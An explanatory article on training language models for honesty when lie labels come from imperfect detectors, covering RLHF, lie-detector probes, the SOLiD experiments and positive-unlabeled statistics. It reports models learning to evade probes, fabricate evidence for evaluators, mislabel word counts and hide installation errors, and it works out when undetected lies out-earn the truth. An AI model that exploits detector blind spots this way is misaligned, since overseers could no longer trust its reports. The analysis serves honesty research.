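# Training AI Models on Detected Lies Only: Honesty Training with Biased Labels

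## How honesty training gets its labels and which lies go unlabelled

Language models sometimes give answers that contradict their own information. Honesty training tries to stop this. Developers collect a model's responses, label the lies, and adjust the model to make honest responses more likely and lies less likely. The labels come from a human reviewer, a second AI model or an automatic lie detector, none of which catches every lie. An undetected lie stays in the training data unlabelled, where it may look like an honest answer, or even look better than one.

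A statistician would call this a problem of selectively observed labels. A response gets the label "lie" only if it is a lie and is detected. The harm from undetected lies depends on how the training works and what the developer does with unflagged responses.

### From preference labels to a trained model

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. They train a network to predict text, tune it to answer questions, and then improve its answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes for newcomers. The raw material is the *preference label*, a record that a labeller chose one of two responses to the same prompt and rejected the other. From many such labels developers train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, which learns to score chosen responses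 above rejected ones. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a} + e^{R_b}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin flip. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. At this stage researchers call the model the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses. No labeller reads the new responses. If the labellers consistently missed some kind of lie, the reward model has probably learned to miss it too, in every response it scores. This training is *on-policy* because it uses responses the current model generates. *Off-policy* methods use responses written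 beforehand or by another source, so the model has less chance to learn which lies the scoring misses.

Because the reward model makes mistakes, a policy that maximises its score alone may end up exploiting them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual safeguard, a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

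$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *r* is the learned reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, the KL term measures how far the policy's distribution π_θ has drifted from the reference π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. If the reference model is honest, the penalty makes dishonesty harder to learn. But it also makes any lies the reference model already tells harder to train away.

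### What counts as a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. It makes an honest mistake when it states a belief that is false. Suppose the true poverty rate is 11.4%. A model that believes the rate is 9% and says so is mistaken, while a model that believes it is 11.4% and writes 4% in a press statement has lied. Ren and colleagues find out what a model believes by asking about the same fact several times, without any pressure to lie, and looking for a consistent answer.

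A reviewer who only checks answers against the facts will label honest mistakes as lies, and training on those labels will penalise the model for reporting its information faithfully. The model might then learn to hedge, or to guess what the reviewer thinks. Counting errors as lies also distorts measurements of honesty. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 87%) while honesty tended to fall (−60%). A developer who counted errors as lies would have seen honesty appear to improve.

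Beliefs are hard to verify, though. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a similar definition but don't require intent. They point out that a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models believed their false statements were false.

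Here, a lie is a response that contradicts either what someone has told the model or what the model itself represents as true. A reviewer can check for the first kind fairly easily by comparing the response with the prompt. Checking for the second kind requires information about the model's internal state or its answers elsewhere.

### Lie detectors and their two error rates

A *lie detector* is any classifier that scores how likely a response is to be a lie. One common kind is the *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Another is a language model that reads the response or the written reasoning before it. A third kind uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up yes-or-no questions.

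Whatever the kind, the developer picks a threshold. The detector flags responses that score above it and passes the rest, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Caught lie: 176 | Missed lie: 34 |
| Honest | False alarm: 41 | Honest pass: 9,749 |

The counts in the table are illustrative and based on a monitor that OpenAI used to read the reasoning of its GPT-5-thinking model. According to the think tank AEI's summary of OpenAI's report, deceptive reasoning appeared in 2.1% of responses, the monitor catches 84% of the cases, and 81% of its flags are correct. The table applies these figures to 10,000 responses and assumes that 2.1% is the true rate.

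The *detection rate* (true positive rate, TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 84%. The *false alarm rate* (false positive rate, FPR) is the share of honest responses that it flags, here 41 out of 9,790, or 0.4%. Calculating either rate from its row of the table requires knowing which responses are lies. A developer who doesn't already know this sees only the column totals, 217 flagged responses and 9,783 passed ones, and can't tell which of the passed ones are the 34 missed lies.

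A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. Published detection rates deserve some suspicion. The makers of one well-known probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the probe missed about 27 lies in every 100 rather than at most 4.

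### Why developers check selectively

The obvious remedy is to have someone reliable check everything, but this is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Experts who take their time cost more than other human labellers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) treat such experts' judgments as the standard of correctness, but call them too expensive for large-scale training.

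Cheaper reviewers can be fooled, and training can make a model better at fooling them. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and compared the model before and after RLHF. The model's correctness barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another. The study didn't establish which of the wrong answers the model represented as wrong, but evaluators' feedback suggested that the trained model had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate evidence, which is at least close to lying.

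AI reviewers often err in the same direction. In 14 of the 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers, each of which rewards an invalid solution. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI experiment in which a model was trained to write sentences of prescribed lengths, with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model began adding "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. In the example they print, the model had written in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, so the confident label comes close to a lie in the sense used here.

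A developer on a budget therefore splits the labelling between humans and AI. Lambert notes that studies of general preference data find the best results when difficult cases go to humans and most of the rest go to AI labellers. For honesty training, the developer can use a lie detector to determine which cases count as difficult.

### Three ways to treat the responses that pass

The detector flags some responses and passes the others. How the developer uses the passed responses determines how a missed lie affects training. The names used below for the different designs are not standard terms, and real pipelines can mix the designs.

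In *pass-as-honest* labelling, the developer records every unflagged response as honest. If honest responses receive a reward of 1 and flagged ones −1, a missed lie receives 1, the same as the truth, so training can favour the lie if it has any other advantage. For example, users may like it better.

*Flagged-only* labelling sends flagged responses to a trusted labeller, an expensive reviewer who recognises lies, and leaves all other responses out of the training data. The trusted labeller corrects false alarms, but lies the detector missed get no label. This is somewhat safer than labelling them wrongly. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, including kinds of lie that never reached the trusted labeller. It extrapolates those scores from the lies that were caught. The scores may be suitably low if the missed and caught lies are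 alike, but there is no particular reason to expect a close resemblance, because the detector's blind spots determined which lies were left out.

The problem is worst with *cheap-labeller* labelling. Flagged responses again go to the trusted labeller, but the responses that the detector passes go to an inexpensive reviewer who prefers a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth. Missed lies therefore win most of their comparisons. The reward model learns to score them above the truth, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards similar responses. A better detector leaves fewer such lies in the data but doesn't reduce the extra reward that each remaining one gets.

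### The running example: SOLiD

Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a controlled version of the cheap-labeller design in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They call the procedure Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues ran it on models of up to 405 billion parameters.

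The experiments use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each example contains background facts for an AI assistant, at least one of them awkward, along with a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app's assistant is told that usage rose 12% and that an internal log shows a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to underage users on 1 September. The chief financial officer has heard rumours and asks whether anything unusual happened. The truthful reply admits the incident and its cause. The deceptive reply denies any unusual incident, says the system has been working normally, and correctly reports the 12% rise in usage.

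Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive when it directly contradicts the earlier conversation. This is the easily checked half of the definition above, and it keeps honest mistakes about the wider world out of the data. It also produces some odd labels. In the app example, the reply counts as truthful even though it says that the company is investigating the glitch and working on fixes, which the printed background facts neither mention nor contradict. And when the context contains the answer, Cundy and Gleave would class "Honestly, I'm not sure" as false, whereas the MASK benchmark treats evasion separately from lying.

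The pipeline starts with the detector. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples, with their true labels, to stand for the expensive expert work. On 2,925 of them they train a probe that reads the middle layer of the model at the end of the response, and they use another 325 to set its threshold. A further 5% is for the final evaluation. The remaining 58,500 examples go through the labelling step, where the probe routes each response and the response receives a reward:

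| Response | Probe's verdict | Who reviews it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Passed | Cheap labeller | 2 |
| Truth | Passed | Cheap labeller | 1 |
| Truth | Flagged | Trusted labeller | 1 |
| Lie | Flagged | Trusted labeller | −1 |

Neither labeller is a real person or model. A fixed rule plays both parts. The cheap one represents a non-expert or a weaker model that plausible lies can fool, and the trusted one an expert or a stronger model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the rewards into preference labels, so a missed lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their own formula gives 12%, the number that Hollinsworth and colleagues report.)

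Cundy and Gleave first train the model to imitate the responses labelled as preferred, which produces the reference model for the KL penalty. They then either train a reward model on the preference labels and run GRPO, an on-policy algorithm, or skip the reward model and use DPO, an off-policy method. They use the probe only for labelling, so the policy never receives its score directly and can learn about the probe's weaknesses only through the preferences. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to lie, since the best-scoring policy is one that lies without detection. Some of their trained models became honest, while others learned to evade the probe.

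A developer could easily build such a scheme without noticing. Cundy and Gleave remark that giving ordinary reviewers a "deception alarm" is equivalent, because the reviewers act as trusted labellers when the alarm sounds and as cheap labellers when it doesn't.

How much labelling the probe saves depends on how common lies are. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, a probe with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate sends 48,600 responses to the trusted labeller, about two in five. If only a tenth of the same 120,000 responses were lies, it would send 10,680. A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips these reviews and automatically gives every flagged response −1, so truthful responses that set off a false alarm get the same −1 as caught lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues present it as a substitute for when false alarms are rare.

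Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that two features of the set-up make it cleaner than real preference labelling. Separate labellers score the two responses in a pair, whereas one labeller would normally compare them. Every pair also contains one honest response and one lie, whereas in ordinary preference data both responses might be honest, or neither. Pairs of honest answers are also the reason to keep cheap labellers, because, as Cundy and Gleave note, they can still tell a good honest answer from a poor one. DolusChat doesn't measure answer quality, so the experiments leave that benefit out.

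## What a classifier learns when missed lies count as honest

Under pass-as-honest labelling, a developer trains a classifier, or a reward model that works in much the same way, to distinguish detected lies from a set of honest responses and missed lies. Even a classifier that does this perfectly can be badly wrong about which responses are lies.

Statisticians call this problem *positive-unlabeled learning*. Some positives, in this case lies, are labeled, and the remaining examples are an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives. Much of the research concerns medicine, because patients' records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed.

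### What the labels measure

Let *y* = 1 if a response is a lie and 0 if it is honest. Let *s* = 1 if the labelling process records the response as a lie and 0 otherwise. The features *x* are whatever the classifier can use, such as the prompt, the wording of the response or the model's activations. The *detection probability* e(x) = P(s=1 | x, y=1) is the chance that the process catches a lie with features *x*. Statisticians call it the propensity score.

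Suppose for now that no honest response ends up with the label "lie". This is true if a trusted labeller checks every flag. The chance that a response gets the label is then

$$P(s=1\mid x) = P(s=1\mid x,y=1)\,P(y=1\mid x) + P(s=1\mid x,y=0)\,P(y=0\mid x)$$

The last product is zero, because honest responses never get the label, which leaves

$$P(s=1\mid x) = e(x)\,P(y=1\mid x)$$

A response gets labeled a lie only if it is a lie and someone or something catches it. The probability of the label is therefore the probability that the response is a lie times the probability that it is caught if it is one. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) derive this identity in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*.

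A classifier trained on these labels estimates the left-hand side, the probability that a response is a detected lie. More data and a bigger model bring it closer to the product e(x)P(y=1 | x), not to P(y=1 | x). Testing it on held-out responses won't expose the problem if the same process labelled them, because the classifier will predict those labels well.

In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) describe treating all unlabelled examples as negative as the most naive assumption, but add that people often do it because it lets them use standard software. The resulting scores are too low wherever the labelling process misses lies. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) note in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that this bias grows as the labelled share of the positives shrinks.

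If the developer uses a detector's flags without checking them, false alarms add a second term, f(x)P(y=0 | x), where f(x) is the chance that the detector flags an honest response with features *x*. This term matters most when lies are rare, as in the table based on OpenAI's monitor, where nearly a fifth of the flagged responses are honest. The rest of this discussion assumes the more favorable case, in which f(x) is zero.

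### If every lie is equally likely to be caught

The identity is harmless under *constant detection*, when e(x) is the same number *c* for every lie. The statistical literature calls this "selected completely at random" (SCAR). It would hold, for example, if a reviewer who recognised every lie checked a random half of the responses.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the classifier's score is the true probability of a lie multiplied by *c*, the fraction of lies that are labeled. The classifier therefore ranks responses correctly, and dividing its score by *c* gives the true probability. No correct score can exceed *c*, so the threshold for flagging responses that are more likely than not to be lies is half of *c* rather than 50%. In one demonstration, they generated 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, kept labels on only a fifth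 of the positives, and estimated *c* at 0.193 against a true value of 0.2. The corrected classifier nearly matched one trained on all the labels.

The chance of detection is rarely constant. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of security blocklists, which contain mostly well-known types of malicious data. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) gives the example of doctors, who are more likely to diagnose severe cases of a disease than mild ones. Some lies are likewise easier to detect than others. A reviewer who can see the prompt will usually notice when a response flatly contradicts it, but may be unable to check a model's claim that it has tested some code.

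### How the ranking reverses

*Feature-dependent detection*, or "selected at random" (SAR), means that a lie's chance of being caught varies with *x*. It can do damage beyond lowering the classifier's scores. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 responses of each of two kinds. Kind A might be claims about work the model did out of sight, and kind B might be statements that a reviewer can compare with the prompt.

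| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 600 | 200 |
| Chance of catching each lie | 10% | 90% |
| Caught lies | 60 | 180 |
| Missed lies, labelled honest | 540 | 20 |
| Share of responses labelled as lies | 6% | 18% |

Responses of kind A are lies three times as often as those of kind B, but the classifier scores kind B as three times as suspicious. If 50% of the lies of each kind were detected, the last row would show 30% for A and 10% for B, which are half the true rates but in the right order.

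The ranking flips whenever detection rates differ by a larger factor than lying rates do. Here a lie of kind B is nine times as likely to be caught, while lies are three times as common in kind A. A developer who used the scores to pick the most trustworthy responses would choose kind A, even though 540 of the 940 kind A responses labelled honest are lies.

Knowing the overall detection rate doesn't fix this. The process caught 240 of the 800 lies, or 30%. If the developer learned that figure and divided both scores by it, as Elkan and Noto's correction calls for, the estimated lie rates would be 20% for kind A and 60% for kind B. These estimates would correctly total 800 lies, but the two rates would be swapped.

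The ranking is preserved if the probability of detection rises with the probability of a lie, because both factors in the product then rise together. In their survey, Bekker and Davis call this the probabilistic gap assumption and consider it natural in many applications. For example, diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. For lies, the assumption would require the kinds of response that contain the most lies to be the ones where lies are easiest to detect. There is some reason to doubt this, because honesty training penalises the kinds of lie that get caught, and the kinds that remain common may be those that escape detection.

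Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated both situations with synthetic patients, half of whom would eventually develop a condition. Doctors diagnosed about half of those before the study ended. The best achievable AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, was 0.90. A naive classifier reached 0.81 when the features that drove the disease were unrelated to the timing of diagnosis, 0.86 when high-risk patients tended to get earlier diagnoses, and 0.75 when they tended to get later ones.

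### Where this sits among missing-data problems

Statisticians have a standard vocabulary for gaps in data, which goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made the data go missing. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the answer with a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading:

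- If the batteries run out, the readings are *missing completely at random*. The remaining ones are still representative.
- If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has noted the surface each time, the readings are *missing at random*. The analyst can compare like with like, surface by surface.
- If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the readings are *missing not at random*. The weight itself affects whether anyone sees it, and the surviving readings are misleading.

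Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, modelled feature-dependent detection on "missing at random". Under this assumption, chance alone decides which lies with the same features get a label.

But this holds only among the lies. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that only positives can ever receive a label, so in Rubin's scheme the labels in every problem of this type are missing not at random. This includes problems with constant detection. In kind B of the example, a lie has a 90% chance of being labelled and an honest response has no chance. An analyst who treated the labels as missing at random would see that all 180 labelled responses of kind B are lies and conclude that the other 820 probably are too.

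When a trusted labeller reviews a flagged response and finds it honest, a developer can improve the data by recording that verdict as an honest label, separate from the unchecked responses. Whether a response has a label then depends only on the detector's score, which the developer has, so the labels are missing at random given the score. The benefit is limited because every response below the threshold is still unlabelled, with no similar labelled responses to compare it with.

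A fixed detector with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict on the same response every time, so if *x* describes the response completely, e(*x*) can only be 0 or 1. A value such as 10% describes a group of responses that share the same *x* but differ in ways *x* leaves out. Kumagai and colleagues, like most researchers who work on biased labels, assume that e(*x*) is above zero for practically every positive. A detector that never catches some kind of lie violates this assumption, and reweighting the lies it does catch cannot make up for the missing kind.

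### When detection depends on something unrecorded

Sometimes a reviewer misses a lie for a reason outside *x*, such as not knowing the drug that a response describes. Since the data contain only the response, the classifier's input is the same whether or not the reviewer knows the drug.

Suppose the reviewer knows the subject of half the responses, and catches 90% of the lies on familiar subjects but 10% on unfamiliar ones. If 40% of the responses on each kind of subject are lies, the reviewer catches half the lies overall. The identity holds with e(x) = 50%, which is the catch rate averaged over the reviewer's unrecorded knowledge of the subject.

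Now suppose the model lies in 10% of its responses on familiar subjects and 70% on unfamiliar ones. The overall lie rate is still 40%, but the reviewer labels only 8% of responses as lies, compared with 20% before, so the effective detection probability falls from 50% to 20%. A developer who had tested the reviewer on planted lies spread evenly across subjects would estimate a detection probability of 50%, divide 8% by it, and report that 16% of responses are lies.

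Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) write in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on unobserved variables. That seems too strong for the even case, where an average detection probability is enough until the pool of reviewers changes. It is about right for the uneven case, where e(x) depends on how the model distributes its lies and can't be measured by testing the reviewer alone. The practical remedy is to include the cause in *x* by recording who reviewed each response, what they knew and how long they took.

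### Why caught lies don't reveal how common lies are

So far the examples have started from known lie rates and worked out what the labels would look like. A developer has to go in the other direction, from 6% and 18% back to the lie rates, and there are many ways to do it:

| | Lies in A | Caught in A | Lies in B | Caught in B | Lies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check lies | 60% | 10% | 20% | 90% | 40% |
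| Constant detection | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Perfect detection | 6% | 100% | 18% | 100% | 12% |

Every row predicts exactly the same labels. The lie rate and the detection probability are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even infinite data of this sort couldn't determine them. Weng and Engelhard trace the problem to the likelihood, the formula that measures how well a model fits the data, in which the two quantities appear only as a product. The fit stays the same if one is multiplied by a constant and the other divided by it, or if the two are swapped. In 2018, Bekker and Davis similarly observed that the bottom row's combination, a naive classifier and a model that assumes perfect detection, explains the data perfectly.

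A drop in caught lies does not by itself show that honesty training has worked. If the number of caught lies falls by half, the model may be lying half as often, or it may be lying as often as before in ways that are half as likely to be caught.

The caught lies set a minimum lie rate of 6% for kind A and 18% for kind B. Assuming constant detection also sets a maximum, because a *c* below 18% would put the lie rate for kind B above 100%. The overall lie rate would then be between 12% and 67%, which is too wide a range to be a useful estimate.

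*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) proves a version of the result for the case where labelled positives and unlabelled examples come from separate samples and the labelled positives may be unrepresentative. Any share of positives among the unlabelled examples that is smaller than the true share fits the data just as well, as long as the negatives are described differently to match.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

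Separating the lie rate from the detection rate requires an assumption from outside the data. If lies are detected at a constant rate *c*, it is enough to find a region of *x* where every response is a lie. The share of responses labelled as lies there equals *c*, and dividing the labelled share elsewhere by *c* gives the lie rate. Bekker and Davis's survey lists several versions of this assumption. The strictest is that lies and honest responses never overlap in their features. The weakest, called irreducibility, is that the distribution of honest responses isn't a mixture containing the distribution of lies.

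A developer can easily make such an assumption by accident. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of *c* is the classifier's average score on the labelled positives, and their proof that it works assumes that each of those examples has features that guarantee it is positive. In the two-kind example with constant 50% detection, 300 caught lies score 30% and 100 score 10%. The average is 25%, half the true value of *c*, so the developer would estimate that 80% of responses are lies when 40% are.

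When detection depends on an example's features, training requires further assumptions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis suggest assuming that detection depends on only some of the features the classifier uses. Developers can then group the data by those features. The detection rate is constant within each group, so the method for constant detection applies, provided that each group has a region where every example is certain to be positive. Their earlier 2018 paper gives the example of labelling web pages as commercial. Any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever tags the labeller looked at when choosing pages to label.

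Weng and Engelhard's simulations show how much this restriction matters. Each synthetic patient had four features, two of which affected the disease and two the timing of diagnosis. A method that fitted both a disease model and a detection model reached an AUC of 0.90, the best possible, when the researchers limited the detection model to the two features that drove detection. When the detection model could use all four, the AUC averaged 0.57, well below the naive classifier's 0.81. In a version where detection didn't depend on the features, the naive classifier scored 0.90 and the unrestricted method 0.24, which means it ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order. Weng and Engelhard's explanation is that the detection model has the easier task, learns first and picks up the pattern that the disease model should learn.

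For lies, the restriction is plausible in some pipelines. If a reviewer reads only the text and the classifier also uses the model's activations, detection depends on the text alone. The developer would still need some pattern of activations that always accompanies a lie, for every kind of text. If a probe detects the lies, detection also depends on the activations, and nobody can say in advance which of thousands of dimensions the probe responds to. Weng and Engelhard had this problem with real medical records, where a 256-dimensional vector described each child. A flexible neural network that also used the dates of diagnosis gave the best result, while a more rigid model that used the dates did poorly. All the positive-unlabeled methods they tested, which don't use dates, beat the naive classifier.

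Another option is to assume a mathematical form for both curves. Furmańczyk and colleagues show that if the lie probability and the detection probability both follow logistic curves that vary with the features, the labels determine the two curves but not which is which. To tell them apart, they assume that the lie curve's coefficients are larger in total than the detection curve's. Here, that means the features must predict whether a response is a lie more strongly than whether a lie gets caught. A detector that is very good at catching some kinds of lie and very bad at catching others could easily violate this assumption.

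Kumagai and colleagues instead use confidence scores. If each caught lie comes with the probability that a response with its features is a lie, dividing the classifier's score by that probability gives e(x). For kind A, 6% divided by 60% gives 10%, the correct value. Inaccurate scores can still recover the best ranking if they put the cases in the right order. But a trusted labeller who has just confirmed a lie will be nearly certain about it, whether it is of kind A or kind B. The method needs a judgment of how suspicious the response looked before the lie was confirmed, from someone who doesn't share the detector's blind spots.

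All of these assumptions are about lies that nobody has caught, so they can't be verified using the caught lies. A random audit avoids the problem by giving trusted labels to some responses that the detector passed.

### Testing for constant detection

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk's 2024 paper offers a statistical test of whether detection is constant. If it is, the caught lies should look like a random sample of all the lies. The difficulty is that nobody has the full set of lies to compare them with, so the test builds a substitute:

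1. Take an assumed overall lie rate and work out how many lies there should be.
2. Train a naive classifier, and add the highest-scoring unlabelled responses to the caught lies until the set is that large.
3. Draw random samples from this set, 300 times in the experiments, as if detection were constant.
4. Reject constant detection if the real caught lies differ from the whole set more than nearly all the random samples do.

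On seven real datasets with artificial labelling, two of the four ways of measuring the difference kept false rejections within the intended 5%. Of those two, the one Teisseyre and colleagues recommend, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, was usually better at detecting real departures from constant detection. When labelling depended strongly on a single feature, it rejected constant detection in 57% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. When labelling depended more weakly on a combination of features, the rejection rate was as low as 5% on one dataset. So a pass is weak evidence that detection is constant. The test's alternative hypothesis also covers only features in the data, not unrecorded causes such as a reviewer's knowledge.

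A rejection is hard to interpret too. The test requires the overall lie rate, which can't be determined from caught lies, and Teisseyre and colleagues found that setting this rate too high often led to false rejections. The test also fills in the set of lies with the responses that the naive classifier ranks highest. This is justified only if the classifier ranks responses correctly, and their proof that it does assumes constant detection. Their guarantee about false rejections applies when the filled-in set contains exactly the true lies.

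The two-kind example fails that condition badly. With the correct lie rate of 40%, the test has to add 560 responses to the 240 caught lies, and it takes them all from kind B, which has the higher score. The filled-in set is then 92.5% kind B, while the caught lies are only 75% kind B, so the test rejects constant detection. That rejection is correct if kind A lies are hard to check. But the same labels and overall lie rate would also arise if every lie had a 30% chance of being caught, and then the rejection would be wrong.

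## When a missed lie earns more reward than the truth

When a developer turns labels into rewards, missed lies change which responses training favours. Training pushes the model towards lying if lies earn more reward on average than the truth, counting both the lies the labelling process catches and the ones it misses.

### The break-even detection rate

A lie with detection probability *e* has an average reward of

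$$\bar{R}_{\text{lie}} = e\,R_{\text{caught}} + (1-e)\,R_{\text{missed}}$$

Cundy and Gleave use this formula, with the probe's overall detection rate as *e*, to compare ways of spending expert labels. Setting the average equal to the reward for the truth and solving for *e* gives a break-even rate, below which lying pays:

$$e^{*} = \frac{R_{\text{missed}} - R_{\text{truth}}}{R_{\text{missed}} - R_{\text{caught}}}$$

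The numerator is how much more an undetected lie earns than the truth. The denominator is how much detection reduces a lie's reward. In SOLiD, a missed lie earns 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, so the average lie earns 2 − 3*e* and the break-even rate is one third. With a probe that catches 80% of lies, the average lie earns −0.4, far less than the truth.

The threshold depends on how highly the cheap labellers score a convincing lie. If missed lies earned 4 instead of 2, lying would earn more on average than telling the truth at any detection rate below 60%. Under pass-as-honest labelling, a missed lie earns exactly what the truth does, so the threshold is zero and even occasional detection makes lying earn less on average. False alarms raise the threshold if nobody corrects them. SOLiD-Defer gives a flagged truth −1, so the truth earns 1 − 2*f* on average, where *f* is the false alarm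 rate. Lying then earns more below a detection rate of 34% if *f* is 1%, and below 40% if *f* is 10%.

### Break-even with preference labels

SOLiD's standard reward model never sees these rewards, only preference labels, in which a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12%. A reward model that can't tell caught lies from missed ones will give all lies the same score, based on how often lies win overall:

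| Detection rate | Average reward of a lie (truth = 1) | Share of comparisons a lie wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 73% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 61% |
| 33% | 1.00 | 53% |
| 38% | 0.86 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 43% |
| 80% | −0.40 | 24% |

Lies win half their comparisons with the truth when the detection rate is about 38%. Between 33% and 38%, the average lie earns less than the truth under the assigned rewards, but the reward model would still score it higher. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap in reward grows. A caught lie earns two points less than the truth, which puts its win rate 38 percentage points below 50%, while a missed lie earns one point more, which puts its win rate 23 percentage points above. The penalty for a caught lie is therefore twice the bonus for a missed one, but it has less than twice the effect on the win rate.

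Actual reward models can partly distinguish caught lies from missed ones. Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger version directly on the assigned rewards and checked how often its prediction came within 0.5 of the correct value. When the probe caught around 60% of lies, the predictions were that close for about 80% of the caught lies and 70% of the missed ones. When the probe caught 88%, the figure for missed lies was only about 35%, partly because a better probe leaves fewer missed lies to learn from. Better detection therefore lowers the average reward for lying and makes it harder for the reward model to learn which lies still earn a high reward.

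### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

SOLiD assumes that cheap labellers prefer a lie they haven't noticed to the truth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) earlier derived this kind of preference from limits on what evaluators can observe. In its model, an AI system sees everything that happens, while a human evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. The paper proves that standard RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, rates policies by how good their behaviour looks to the evaluator. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

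Lang and colleagues show that when the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the evaluator overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would. In *overjustification*, it sacrifices real performance to stop the evaluator from underestimating it.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so suppression matters only after a failure, when it replaces a visible error with silence. If *p* is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, hiding pays when

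$$p\,R_{\text{hidden}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{skipped}} > R_{\text{error}}$$

The same average-reward formula applies here, with the probability the evaluator assigns to concealment in place of the detection probability. For example, if the evaluator values a hidden failure at −10, a skipped installation at 0 and a visible error at −5, hiding the error earns more reward than showing it when the evaluator thinks concealment is less than 50% likely. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the point the theory predicted.

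More suspicion isn't always better, though. In a companion example, a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, the agent produces long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. An honest model may likewise learn to pad its answers with evidence if reviewers doubt plain ones.

### Two kinds of lie with one average

In the software example, every hidden failure leaves the same silent log, so the agent can produce the evaluator's blind spot whenever it needs it. Lie detectors can have blind spots too, and the average detection rate doesn't reveal them. Suppose that 80% of a model's lies contradict something a reviewer can look up, and the rest concern work the reviewer never saw. With SOLiD's rewards:

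| | Checkable lies | Hard-to-check lies | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lies | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of catching each lie | 95% | 5% | 77% |
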